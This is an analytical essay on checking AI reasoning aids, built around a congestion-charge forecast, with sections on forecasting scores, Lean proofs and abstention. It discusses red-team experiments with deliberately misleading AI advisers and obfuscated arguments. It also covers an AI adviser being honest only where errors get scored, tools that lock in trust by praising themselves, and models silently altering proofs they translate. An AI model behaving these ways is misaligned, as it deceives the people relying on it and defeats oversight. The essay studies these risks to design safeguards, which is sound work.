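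If all five members of a group believe the congestion analysis, their opinions will include its conclusion, and the machine will write that the charge should pay for itself. It would do the same with a correct analysis, so *t* equals *f* for this kind of claim. If one member doubts the forecast but can't say why, the machine may write something vaguer, such as that the group wants more evidence on revenue. That describes the group accurately but doesn't help the councillor judge the forecast. The machine is better suited to the dispute over values, such as how much of the cost low-income drivers should bear, where it is reasonable to look for terms that most people can accept.

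### Scoring forecasts

A track record does not depend on agreement among readers, because it compares forecasts with what happened. If the charge has not paid for itself after six years, the forecast that it would was wrong, wherever the mistake lay among its 200 steps.

The Brier score, which graded the judges' confidence in the COVID-19 debates, also works for forecasts that state probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks a charge has a 70% chance of meeting its revenue target in the first six months. If the forecaster says 70%, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.09 if the charge meets the target and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster exaggerates and says 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

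In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term reflects uncertainty the forecaster can't remove. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

A proper score rewards honesty, but it takes many questions to reveal skill. Suppose one forecaster's score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference on single questions typically varies by 0.2 in either direction. The average difference would be twice its standard error only after about 400 questions. A forecaster can answer 400 questions about next month within a year or so, but nobody has a record of 400 six-year forecasts about congestion charges.

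The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people in a continually updated test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model in the comparison, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and many models already did better than the typical member of the public. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

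By that projection, the two should be close to level now. The figures come from models more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since, so today's systems probably perform at least this well and may rank higher. Even if the two are level on average, AI could be better or worse on a particular kind of question, such as how drivers respond to a new charge.

### Tracking the reliability of public figures

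Few politicians or consultants state probabilities, but Forethought's proposed reliability tracking would score their ordinary statements as well. Software would collect a person's public statements, sample them, record when each was made and sort the claims into statements of fact, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the statements of fact with primary sources, much as the fact-checkers described earlier do, and check whether the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Readers would see a separate rating for each type of claim, along with patterns such as a habit of overpromising on one topic.

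Scoring one person could take hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. Forethought estimates the cost at between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result. It also expects unreliable people to attack the ratings, and perhaps to sue or set up rival tools, so it wants the method to be open to inspection.

Vague claims are harder to score. If a consultant says that the charge "should broadly pay its way", Forethought would score several plausible readings and average them. In controversial fields, it would either mark the claim as disputed or let readers choose which sources to trust. Letting readers choose brings back the disagreement over institutions that Andreou and Sirivianos found, because readers who trust different sources will see different track records for the same person.

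People can also game the ratings. Someone who mostly makes safe statements will have an excellent record, and someone whose old predictions look bad can delete them. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and giving credit for interesting claims. Comparing people only on questions they have all answered would help too, but public figures rarely answer the same questions.

These tools don't require anyone to understand the congestion analysis. The councillor could learn that the consultancy's last 20 revenue forecasts were 30% too high on average, and discount the new one accordingly. For an outsider, that may be more useful than any check of the 200 steps. The discount works only if the consultancy still makes the same kinds of errors and has similar reasons to get the answer right. A new client who wants a particular result could change both, as could a new AI model that writes the reports.

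### Short forecasts as a laboratory for long ones

In his 2024 post for Forethought, Finnveden proposes a way to apply lessons from forecasts that people can score to forecasts that they can't. He divides forecasts by time horizon.

| Forecast looks ahead | How the AI could improve |
|---|---|
| A day or so | AI systems write questions about tomorrow's news, forecast the answers and score them, producing enough data to train instincts that nobody can put into words |
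| 1 to 12 months | Researchers tell AI systems to reason in different ways, see which ways work best and teach those |
| More than a year | No outcomes to train on, so people judge the forecasts, using what the medium-term experiments taught them |

Researchers would use the middle row to learn which kinds of argument, and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to accurate forecasts. Finnveden wants these lessons in a form that people can understand. For example, people could apply a finding that arguments from analogy tend to work badly to a 20-year forecast. They couldn't get such guidance from a 100,000-word prompt that happens to produce good scores, because nobody would know why it works or when it might stop working.

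Finnveden proposes two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers try to get the best forecasts they can. In the other, the kind of test mentioned earlier, a red team makes the AI subtly misleading and researchers see whether the people it advises notice. He argues that if the AI fools people about next spring, one should assume that a scheming AI could also fool them about the distant future.

The red-team experiment could provide the test of obfuscated arguments that the debate studies lacked. A red team could build long arguments for false forecasts about the next six months, while an equally able team argued for what it believed. Researchers would record what readers concluded and wait for the outcomes. Events would show which forecasts were bad, so nobody would have to find the flawed step in an argument. With enough questions, the results would give *t* and *f* for any reasoning aid the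 readers used. The experiment would need many questions because, even when a sound argument supports an 80% chance, the event fails to happen one time in five.

Finnveden also suggests testing longer forecasts on the past. If developers trained a model only on texts from before 2010, they could ask it about 2020 and score its answer immediately. Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult because web pages change after publication, so an article dated 2009 may include later edits. One research team used only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. For gaps of a century, there may not be enough old text, and artificial text written by a modern model could introduce later information.

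### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

A good short-term record may come from a rule that fails over longer periods. Suppose that each month there is a 1% chance of a change that would upset a city's traffic forecast, such as a new rail line or a fuel crisis. A forecaster who always assumes that nothing will change is right about 94% of the time over six months but only about 48% of the time over six years. The six-month record is therefore no evidence that the forecaster understands traffic.

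Forecasting skill persists when the questions stay similar. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, which luck alone would not explain.

Forecasting skill seems to last longer on some subjects than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where specialists had no short-range advantage. This supports Finnveden's idea by suggesting that short-range results can indicate on which topics long-range forecasts deserve some trust. With only two topics,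 though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives less reason for confidence. Participants estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave an average of 2.3% and subject experts 8.6%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, and that record didn't make them accurate on this question, though one surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster who said 2.3%. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction, so readers couldn't use track records to decide which long-term estimates to believe.

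Track records may support long-range forecasts better for AI than for people, because a person changes over the years it takes to build a record. Researchers can put thousands of questions to one fixed version of a model, vary the subject and the time span separately, and measure how quickly its accuracy declines. If the decline is smooth from one month to twelve, and continues smoothly to ten years in a model trained only on old texts, it would be reasonable to extend the curve a little further. Someone who distrusts all long-range forecasts would then have to explain why the pattern should change just where the data end.

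A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones, partly because the adviser's incentives change. An adviser who knows that events will expose errors within a year, but not within ten, can be careful and honest about one-year forecasts and careless or dishonest about ten-year ones. The scores on the one-year forecasts would be the same either way. This applies to a consultancy and to an AI that can tell which questions researchers will score. Red-team experiments can estimate how much damage such an adviser could do, but the councillor can't use them to determine whether this adviser is one.

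Some questions never resolve. If the council rejects the charge, nobody will find out whether it would have paid for itself, and if the council adopts it, nobody will see what traffic would have been like without it. Scored forecasts still help with the parts that do resolve. The councillor could ask the consultancy to state in advance what the first year should look like if its assumptions are right, including what share of drivers will have switched to the bus after six months. If the consultancy predicts 15% and the count shows 4%, the council knows five years early that the forecast is probably wrong and which group of assumptions to examine first.

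## How tools could be limited to questions that are cheap to check

The council can count drivers to find out what share switched to the bus. It has no comparable way to check the six-year forecast, and none of the tools described so far can reliably tell a sound 200-step argument for that forecast from an obfuscated one. A tool could therefore follow a checkability limit, a rule that it gives verdicts only on efficiently verifiable questions. On these questions, finding the flaw in a wrong answer takes about as much effort as producing the answer.

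The argument for the limit depends on how often a tool endorses true answers (*t*) and false ones (*f*). Where flaws are easy to find, a tool can endorse most true answers and few false ones. Elsewhere, long arguments bring *t* and *f* close together, so readers learn little from a verdict, although they may still trust it. Prover-estimator debate has a related limit, but it rejects unstable arguments, while a checkability limit excludes whole questions.

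### Deciding which questions qualify

A tool with a checkability limit would work in three steps.

1. Classify the question as efficiently verifiable or not.
2. If it qualifies, ask for a certificate or run a check with a fixed budget. A certificate is evidence that anyone can verify quickly without trusting whoever produced it.
3. Give a verdict if the evidence settles the question, and otherwise abstain.

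Most of the difficulty is in deciding which questions take little work to check. A question could qualify if the right answer has a short proof that can be checked, if we know how much work it takes checkers to find errors planted in answers of that kind, or if events will settle it soon.

Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* gives an example of a certificate. A user asks an AI whether 474,397,531 is prime. The AI can try every divisor up to about 21,781, but a skeptic would have to trust the AI's program or repeat the work. Instead, the AI supplies a Pratt certificate, which lists the prime factors of the number minus one (2, 3, 5 and 251) and a second number whose powers must leave certain remainders when divided by the original number. A skeptic can check these remainders with a few short calculations, and the method stays fast for much larger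 numbers.

The councillor's questions would fare differently under the three tests.

| Question about the congestion charge | Why it does or doesn't qualify | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Do the revenue figures add up? | The spreadsheet serves as a certificate | Redoes the sums and gives a verdict |
| Did another city collect the amount the analysis claims? | Checkers find planted errors in such figures at a known cost | Looks up the accounts and gives a verdict |
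| Will 15% of drivers switch to the bus within six months? | A count will settle it soon | Records the prediction and scores it later |
| Will the charge pay for itself in six years? | It passes none of the tests | Abstains |

Bowers and Ludäscher want every AI answer to come with evidence that outsiders can verify. Their proposal is close to limiting tools to questions that are easy to check, but it is more permissive because they let the standard vary by field and accept structured arguments in law and science.

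### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematicians can already apply this limit to extremely long arguments. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), its Lean version has about 230,000 lines. The kernel checks all of them, whereas a spot check of 20 lines would establish almost nothing about whether the proof is correct.

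The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a theorem that a continuous function reaches a highest value on certain sets, such as a closed interval. The theorem says that some point *x* has a value at least as large as the value at every point *y*. If a translator swaps the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", the formal version says that for every *y* there is some *x* with a value at least as large. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y*. Lean will accept a proof of it, and a reader who knows only that the file compiled (ran without errors) may think Lean confirmed the original theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a file can define a concept from number theory as simply "True" and still compile.

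Translation can also hide a flaw in an argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They told the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof does not support the original argument.

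Such repairs seem to be most common in incorrect steps, where a checker needs to see the error. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of students' proofs, reports that experts found unfaithful translations for 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the software had corrected a student's small mistake because the code would not compile otherwise.

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof shows the same kind of mismatch on a much larger scale. Bastounis and colleagues found several differences between the written paper and the Lean code. For one estimate, the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function and the code requires five, because the two use different methods. The researchers do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution,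 and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A tool could therefore report that the formal theorem is true, but it should not report that Lean had verified the paper.

Estimates of how often formal statements miss the intended meaning vary widely. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 473 of 494 items from 20 research papers faithful, and the other 21 had all passed Lean's checks. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent produced compiling versions of 87% of 227 university-level statements, but two AI judges accepted only 58% as faithful. These judges also reject some faithful translations. Human translators also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the translations, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11.

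Comparing statements is still far less work than reading proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean code for ten results that OpenAI had released in August 2026. The statements a person must read make up 0.263% of that code. However, they rely on 218 definitions written for these proofs, and someone has to compare each one with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had checked this layer. Lean therefore replaces a long search for a flaw with a much shorter check of meaning, but the councillor would still need an expert to do it.

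Programmers face a similar problem when they prove that software meets a specification. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), language models repaired software and proved the repairs correct. When the models did the whole task, including writing the specifications, AI auditors rejected close to two thirds of the specifications.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard library, so checking that it matches the original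 problem should be fairly easy. A tool limited to questions that are easy to check could judge results like this one and would abstain on the 58% without complete Lean proofs.

Mathematicians soon found errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checker from a project Liu belongs to, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it examined. OSVerify uses one AI to propose errors and another to confirm them.

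These corrections don't establish an error rate, because they don't come from a random sample of the release. Errors in a manuscript also don't cast doubt on a theorem with a faithful Lean proof, since the Lean proof may use a different argument. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

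If Sutherland is right, a tool that abstained on all the results without Lean proofs would miss many true theorems, but one that endorsed them all would endorse some false ones. In February 2026, an OpenAI model attempted ten problems from mathematicians' current research, and experts judged about five of its solutions correct, which gives a rough idea of how risky endorsement would have been then. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". The October model is much stronger, so its success rate is probably higher.

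A tool would also have to track which results depend on others. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has solutions. The manuscript on this problem extends the question to fractions and relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. A careful check of the manuscript alone would not be enough to judge its conclusion.

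Which questions are easy to check can change quickly. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution. If those figures are typical, formalizing and verifying a difficult result adds about a fifth to the time spent solving it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised to add Lean proofs as it obtains them. The tool should therefore record when it declined to answer a question and try again later, since a result that doesn't qualify today may qualify in a few months.

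### Claims that fact-checkers choose

Professional fact-checkers have long informally limited themselves to claims they can check. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, looks for statements that rest on a verifiable fact and leaves opinions alone. A human editor decides which statements qualify, and the check is limited to the research the staff can do before publication.

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checkers go beyond such a limit. Fact-checkers sometimes treat a statement that contains several facts as one fact, and they rate claims about causes and future events. Uscinski and Butler thought these habits came from a naive belief that facts are unambiguous, which makes honest disagreement about them look like lying. The forecast that a congestion charge will pay for itself has all three features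 they criticized, since it contains many facts, a causal claim and a prediction.

Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalized from anecdotes and included organizations that didn't check facts regularly. She presented a study that found high consistency between fact-checkers. This is some evidence that they don't pick ratings arbitrarily, but organizations that read the same sources can make the same mistakes.

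Later comparisons suggest that agreement depends on the kind of claim. In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly often on clear truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues examined 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings.

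The two results are compatible because much of the disagreement Lim found was about degrees of truth, which an adjustment for minor differences can remove. Both studies cover only claims that two organizations had chosen to check, so they give no evidence about claims that neither chose to check. For fact-checkers' agreement to count in a tool's favor, the tool would have to stick to clear claims and probably give up fine ratings such as "half true".

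Software now does some of the selection. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), by Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, describes ClaimBuster, a system trained on sentences from American presidential debates. People had sorted these into statements that make no factual claim, factual claims too unimportant to check, and factual claims worth checking. These labels combine a judgment about whether a sentence makes a factual claim with a judgment about whether the claim matters. *Towards Automated Factchecking*, by Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, describes work for the British charity Full Fact in which people labeled only whether a sentence makes a checkable claim, because opinions about importance vary.

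Neither set of labels records how much work a check would take. "The charge will raise $40 million a year" looks as checkable as "the charge raised $40 million last year", since both contain a number and a date. Newer systems can have the same problem for a different reason. X's Community Writer, for example, picks posts by how likely raters are to approve a note, not by how easy the note is to verify. To limit tools to questions that are easy to check, developers would need records of how much work it took to find errors in past claims of each kind.

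### Disputes about the boundary

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether it answers the question. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. A group of physicists later released the Lean code and an assessment. Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit called the announcement misleading in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He argued that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes certain other properties. People have to judge whether the code proves the result OpenAI announced, because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

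Ordinary disputes have the same problem. Supporters of the congestion charge might say that "pays for itself" means revenue exceeds running costs, which the city's accounts would show within a year. Opponents might include construction costs and lost business, which would take much longer to establish, so whoever chooses the definition also decides whether the tool can answer. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), by Bastounis and colleagues, suggests a partial remedy. The audit begins with a written record of the claim in its author's own words, including its conditions and conclusion, which software may not change without a person's approval. This prevents anyone from replacing a hard claim with an easier one during the check, though they could still choose an easy definition beforehand.

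Experts also disagree about borderline cases. *Fyan* (2026) grades how closely a formal statement matches the original text. Experts called 18 of the 51 statements in its middle grade consistent with the text and the other 33 inconsistent. A tool that must answer yes or no needs a policy for such cases, and interested parties will try to influence that policy.

A hard question also contains many easy ones. Suppose the 200-step analysis has 60 uncertain assumptions about drivers and 140 steps that the tool can check. If all 140 are correct, the tool could report that it verified 70% of the analysis. The consultant could then add 400 accurate traffic counts and raise the figure to 90% without making the forecast any more reliable. The limit therefore has to apply to the conclusion, and the tool must keep readers from mistaking verdicts on the steps for a verdict on the whole.

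A check can succeed without testing whether a conclusion is right, as in a legal example from the paper by Bowers and Ludäscher. An AI extracted 40 arguments from the briefs in an American court case, with 52 attacks and 40 supports between them. A program confirmed that all 92 links connected two arguments on the list. The AI called the structure logically coherent but added that an expert would need to judge its legal accuracy. A poorly designed tool could present the same result as proof that the legal conclusion was right.

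### What planted errors can measure

Planted errors are the best of the three tests for questions that have no certificate and won't resolve soon. The method works well if advocates' real mistakes resemble the planted ones.

A checker that finds all of 30 planted errors could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90%, because a checker with that rate would find all 30 about 4% of the time. Suppose that half of all forecasts like the councillor's contain a fatal error and that the checker never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90% of errors, a report of no errors raises the chance that the forecast is sound from 50% to 91%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91. If it detects 90% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, the same report raises the chance to only 67%. Someone who builds obfuscated arguments would try to keep the detection rate for their own errors close to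 zero.

The difference between planted and natural errors is a problem for researchers who build such tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open language models, notes that inserting errors into mathematics papers is effective but can produce mistakes that wouldn't arise in practice.

Developers can use real flaws instead. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 proofs in which conference reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The model rated the flawed proof as worse in 81% of comparisons between a flawed proof and a correct one. This is well above chance, but the sample is small. Tests built from known flaws also can't include flaws that nobody finds, so they tend to make a field look easier to check than it is.

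The operator of a forecasting tool could avoid part of this bias by having a red team plant the errors in obfuscated forecasts, without telling the checker's developers how. The results would still apply only to methods the red team thought of, so the operator should repeat the test as advocates' models improve, and remove a type of question from the tool's list if the checker detects fewer of the planted errors.

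### Abstaining

A tool that abstains needs more than one way to do so. *KernelAudit* (2026), a system that audits graphics-chip code written by language models, uses four verdicts. "Pass" means that the audit found no violation in what it examined, and "fail" requires evidence that the code itself committed a violation. "Inconclusive" means that the conditions for a proper audit weren't met, and "unsupported" means that the system lacks the necessary capability. Neither of the last two counts as a pass. For the councillor, "unsupported" would mean that the tool doesn't judge six-year forecasts at all, while "inconclusive" might mean that the city's accounts were offline that day.

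*KAPPA* (2026) applies a similar rule to statistics papers. When a result depends on theory that Lean's library doesn't contain, the system marks it "unfinished" and names what is missing. On four test papers with answer keys written in advance, 17 of its 19 verdicts matched the key or an outcome the key allowed. It also found the known errors in three published papers. The same AI model without this system found those errors too, but it reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower versions. The rules thus made the verdicts reflect more accurately what had been proved, though seven papers are too few to estimate an error rate.

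Developers can also train models to abstain by changing how answers are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. They suggest stating a confidence threshold and penalizing errors accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points when it answers, so answering beats abstaining only if *p* is above 75%.

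OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models show that abstaining can prevent many errors on short factual questions while losing few correct answers. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained on 52% of all the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong.

However, a confidence threshold can't replace the checkability limit. A model that has read an obfuscated argument may assign 95% confidence to the argument's false conclusion and will then answer. The limit has to depend on the type of question and on measured detection rates, which the argument can't change.

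### Gentler rules

Some designs would let a tool say something useful about a hard question without endorsing an answer.

| Rule | What the councillor might read | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict of "not established" | The evidence doesn't settle whether the charge will pay for itself | It can look like a polite "no" |
| Separate labels for steps | 140 steps checked, 60 not checked | A large checked share looks reassuring |
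| A stated search cost | Two models searched for five hours and found no flaw | The search may have had little chance of finding one |
| Evidence without a verdict | Results from other cities that tried a charge | The choice of cities can favor one side |

"Not established" is the simplest of these, and it would apply equally to sound arguments and to obfuscated ones whose flaws are hard to find. But an opponent of the charge could quote it as a refutation of the forecast, so the tool should also label the opposing forecast "not established."

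Separate labels give readers more information. Bastounis and colleagues use a "proof-changed" label for claims proved by a different argument than the author's. That label would have suited a mismatch like the one over Navier-Stokes. For the congestion analysis, the most useful label would mark the unchecked steps the conclusion depends on. If the conclusion needs all 60 assumptions about drivers, the tool should show that before it lists the 140 steps it checked.

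People can better judge how hard anyone has looked for errors if they are told how much effort the search took. An advisory group on mathematics urged AI companies to disclose the models, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI said each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That figure covers only producing the results, and readers also need to know how much effort went into searching for errors and how likely such a search was to succeed. In one case that Liu describes, twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex found no error in a number theory paper, and OSVerify then found one. Reporting only that twelve reviews had found nothing would have been accurate but misleading.

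A tool could present evidence without a verdict and leave the conclusion to the reader. This suits people who can weigh the evidence, but it brings back the problem that a selection of true facts can create a false impression. The tool could reduce this problem by publishing its selection rule, such as listing every city of more than a million people that has tried a congestion charge.

### How readers interpret a missing verdict

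Experiments suggest that people don't treat abstention as neutral. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified about 90% of the false headlines, but when it said it was unsure about a false headline, people became more likely to believe the headline. Perhaps they assumed that ChatGPT would have recognized a falsehood, in which case an honest abstention raised *f*.

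Silence can have a similar effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people consider the false headlines without warnings more accurate. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, probably because readers could then see that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. A tool limited to questions that are easy to check should therefore visibly mark where it abstains instead of leaving the space blank.

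The wording also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The questions were short and had known answers, and the AI still gave an answer after expressing doubt, so the results may not apply to a tool that declines to answer. A sensible label to test for the councillor would give the reason for declining: "This tool does not judge six-year traffic forecasts, because it cannot reliably find the errors in them."

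## What society loses if tools stay out of hard-to-check questions

A councillor who can't use an AI tool to judge the six-year forecast still has to vote on the congestion charge. The forecast and several other questions that matter to that vote would be excluded if tools were limited to questions whose answers are easy to check. How much society loses from that limit depends largely on how people answer those questions without the tool.

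### The excluded questions

Long-range forecasts are the clearest case, because nobody can score them until long after the decision. The limit would also exclude three other kinds of question that the charge raises.

- Policy trade-offs. Is cleaner air worth the extra cost to people who drive to night shifts? Even if everyone agreed on the size of both effects, they could disagree about which matters more.
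- Contested causes. Traffic fell in another city after it introduced a charge. Was the charge responsible, or was it a recession that began the same year?
- Conceptual and moral questions. Is it fair to make residents pay to use a road that their taxes built?

A limited tool could check parts of each of these questions, such as the date the recession began, but it could not combine those parts into an answer.

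Some excluded questions matter far beyond one city. Forethought's April 2026 article *AI for AI for epistemics* gives the example of digital minds. People may have to decide whether AI systems are conscious. If they get this wrong, they could give control of the future to systems that feel nothing, or mistreat systems that do feel. A tool's makers could not use a certificate or a planted error to check its answer to this question.

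### How much of public debate is checkable

The labeled debate sentences behind ClaimBuster give a rough idea of how much tools would leave out if they avoided hard-to-check questions. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) contains labels for 22,281 sentences that candidates spoke in the 33 American presidential debates between 1960 and 2016.

| Type of sentence | Share | Example |
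|---|---|---|
| Factual claim worth checking | 24% | A candidate voted against tax cuts 127 times |
| Factual claim too unimportant to check | 10% | The speaker is a Methodist minister's son |
| No factual claim | 66% | Raising taxes now would be the worst possible choice |

By this count, about a third of what candidates said consisted of factual claims. The rest includes jokes and rhetorical questions, which nobody needs a tool to judge, but also things voters have to assess, such as promises to make America energy independent and judgments about which policies would work.

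A third is probably too high an estimate of what a limited tool could judge, because these labels don't account for how hard a claim is to check. In 1992, Ross Perot warned that a trade agreement with Mexico would produce a "giant sucking sound" as jobs left the United States. The annotators' final label for this sentence was a factual claim worth checking. Mexican wages were easy to look up, but the sentence is also a forecast and a claim about causes. Arslan and colleagues had told annotators to skip sentences they weren't sure about, and seven of the most reliable annotators skipped Perot's.

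The figures would differ for other kinds of text. A consultant's report contains more numbers than a debate, so a tool could check more of its sentences, but still not its conclusion.

### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

The case for accepting this loss is partly that developers need some signal of which answers are good in order to improve a tool. They can eventually check a forecasting tool against events, but for a tool that clarifies moral concepts, they might have only users' reactions. *AI for AI for epistemics* points out that people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. Developers who train on those reactions may therefore produce a tool that is very good at satisfying people, whether or not it clarifies anything.

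Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for cases where a powerful tool steers people's thinking toward something other than the truth and nobody notices. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Training that rewards approval could easily produce obfuscated arguments. If readers can't find the flaw in one, it earns the same approval as a correct argument, and the developers get no signal that anything is wrong.

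The risk grows as tools improve. Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful just from the general good sense of the underlying models, but sees problems when developers try to make them excellent without a way to assess quality. Human judges could provide some of that assessment, but their labor becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the development. If AI systems do the judging, someone has to establish that the first judge's errors shrink over successive rounds of training. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution, and that very long-run forecasts may have the same problem because their answers, though well defined, arrive too late to train on.

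Forethought's second concern is trust lock-in, in which people rely on an untrustworthy tool that then helps to keep itself in use. Someone could build a supposedly neutral aid that promotes their agenda. More probably, a mediocre product could gain people's trust by arriving first. Adoption and trust reinforce each other, and a company has a commercial reason to let its product praise itself and disparage its rivals.

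Limiting tools to checkable questions protects against epistemic misalignment better than against trust lock-in. The limit keeps tools out of areas where developers have no good signal. But the article's main example of lock-in is a tool that tracks misinformation, and a limited tool would still judge many of the claims that work involves. The limit does make it easier to expose a tool that doesn't deserve trust, because a rival can more easily show that the tool misread another city's accounts than that it was wrong about fairness. Forethought's own remedy for lock-in is to let outsiders audit the tools.

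### Persuasive arguments that no longer count as evidence

Another argument for the limit concerns what happens to readers when convincing arguments become easy to produce. It relies on the idea of undercutting. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, the philosopher John Pollock's account of a program that draws conclusions it may later withdraw, describes an undercutting defeater as a reason that attacks the connection between a premise and a conclusion.

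Suppose a wall looks red, and a visitor concludes that it is red. If the painter says the wall is white, the visitor has evidence against the conclusion. If the visitor instead notices a red lamp shining on the wall, the wall's appearance no longer supports the conclusion, because the wall would look red under that lamp even if it were white. The lamp is an undercutting defeater because it removes this support without giving any evidence that the wall is some other color.

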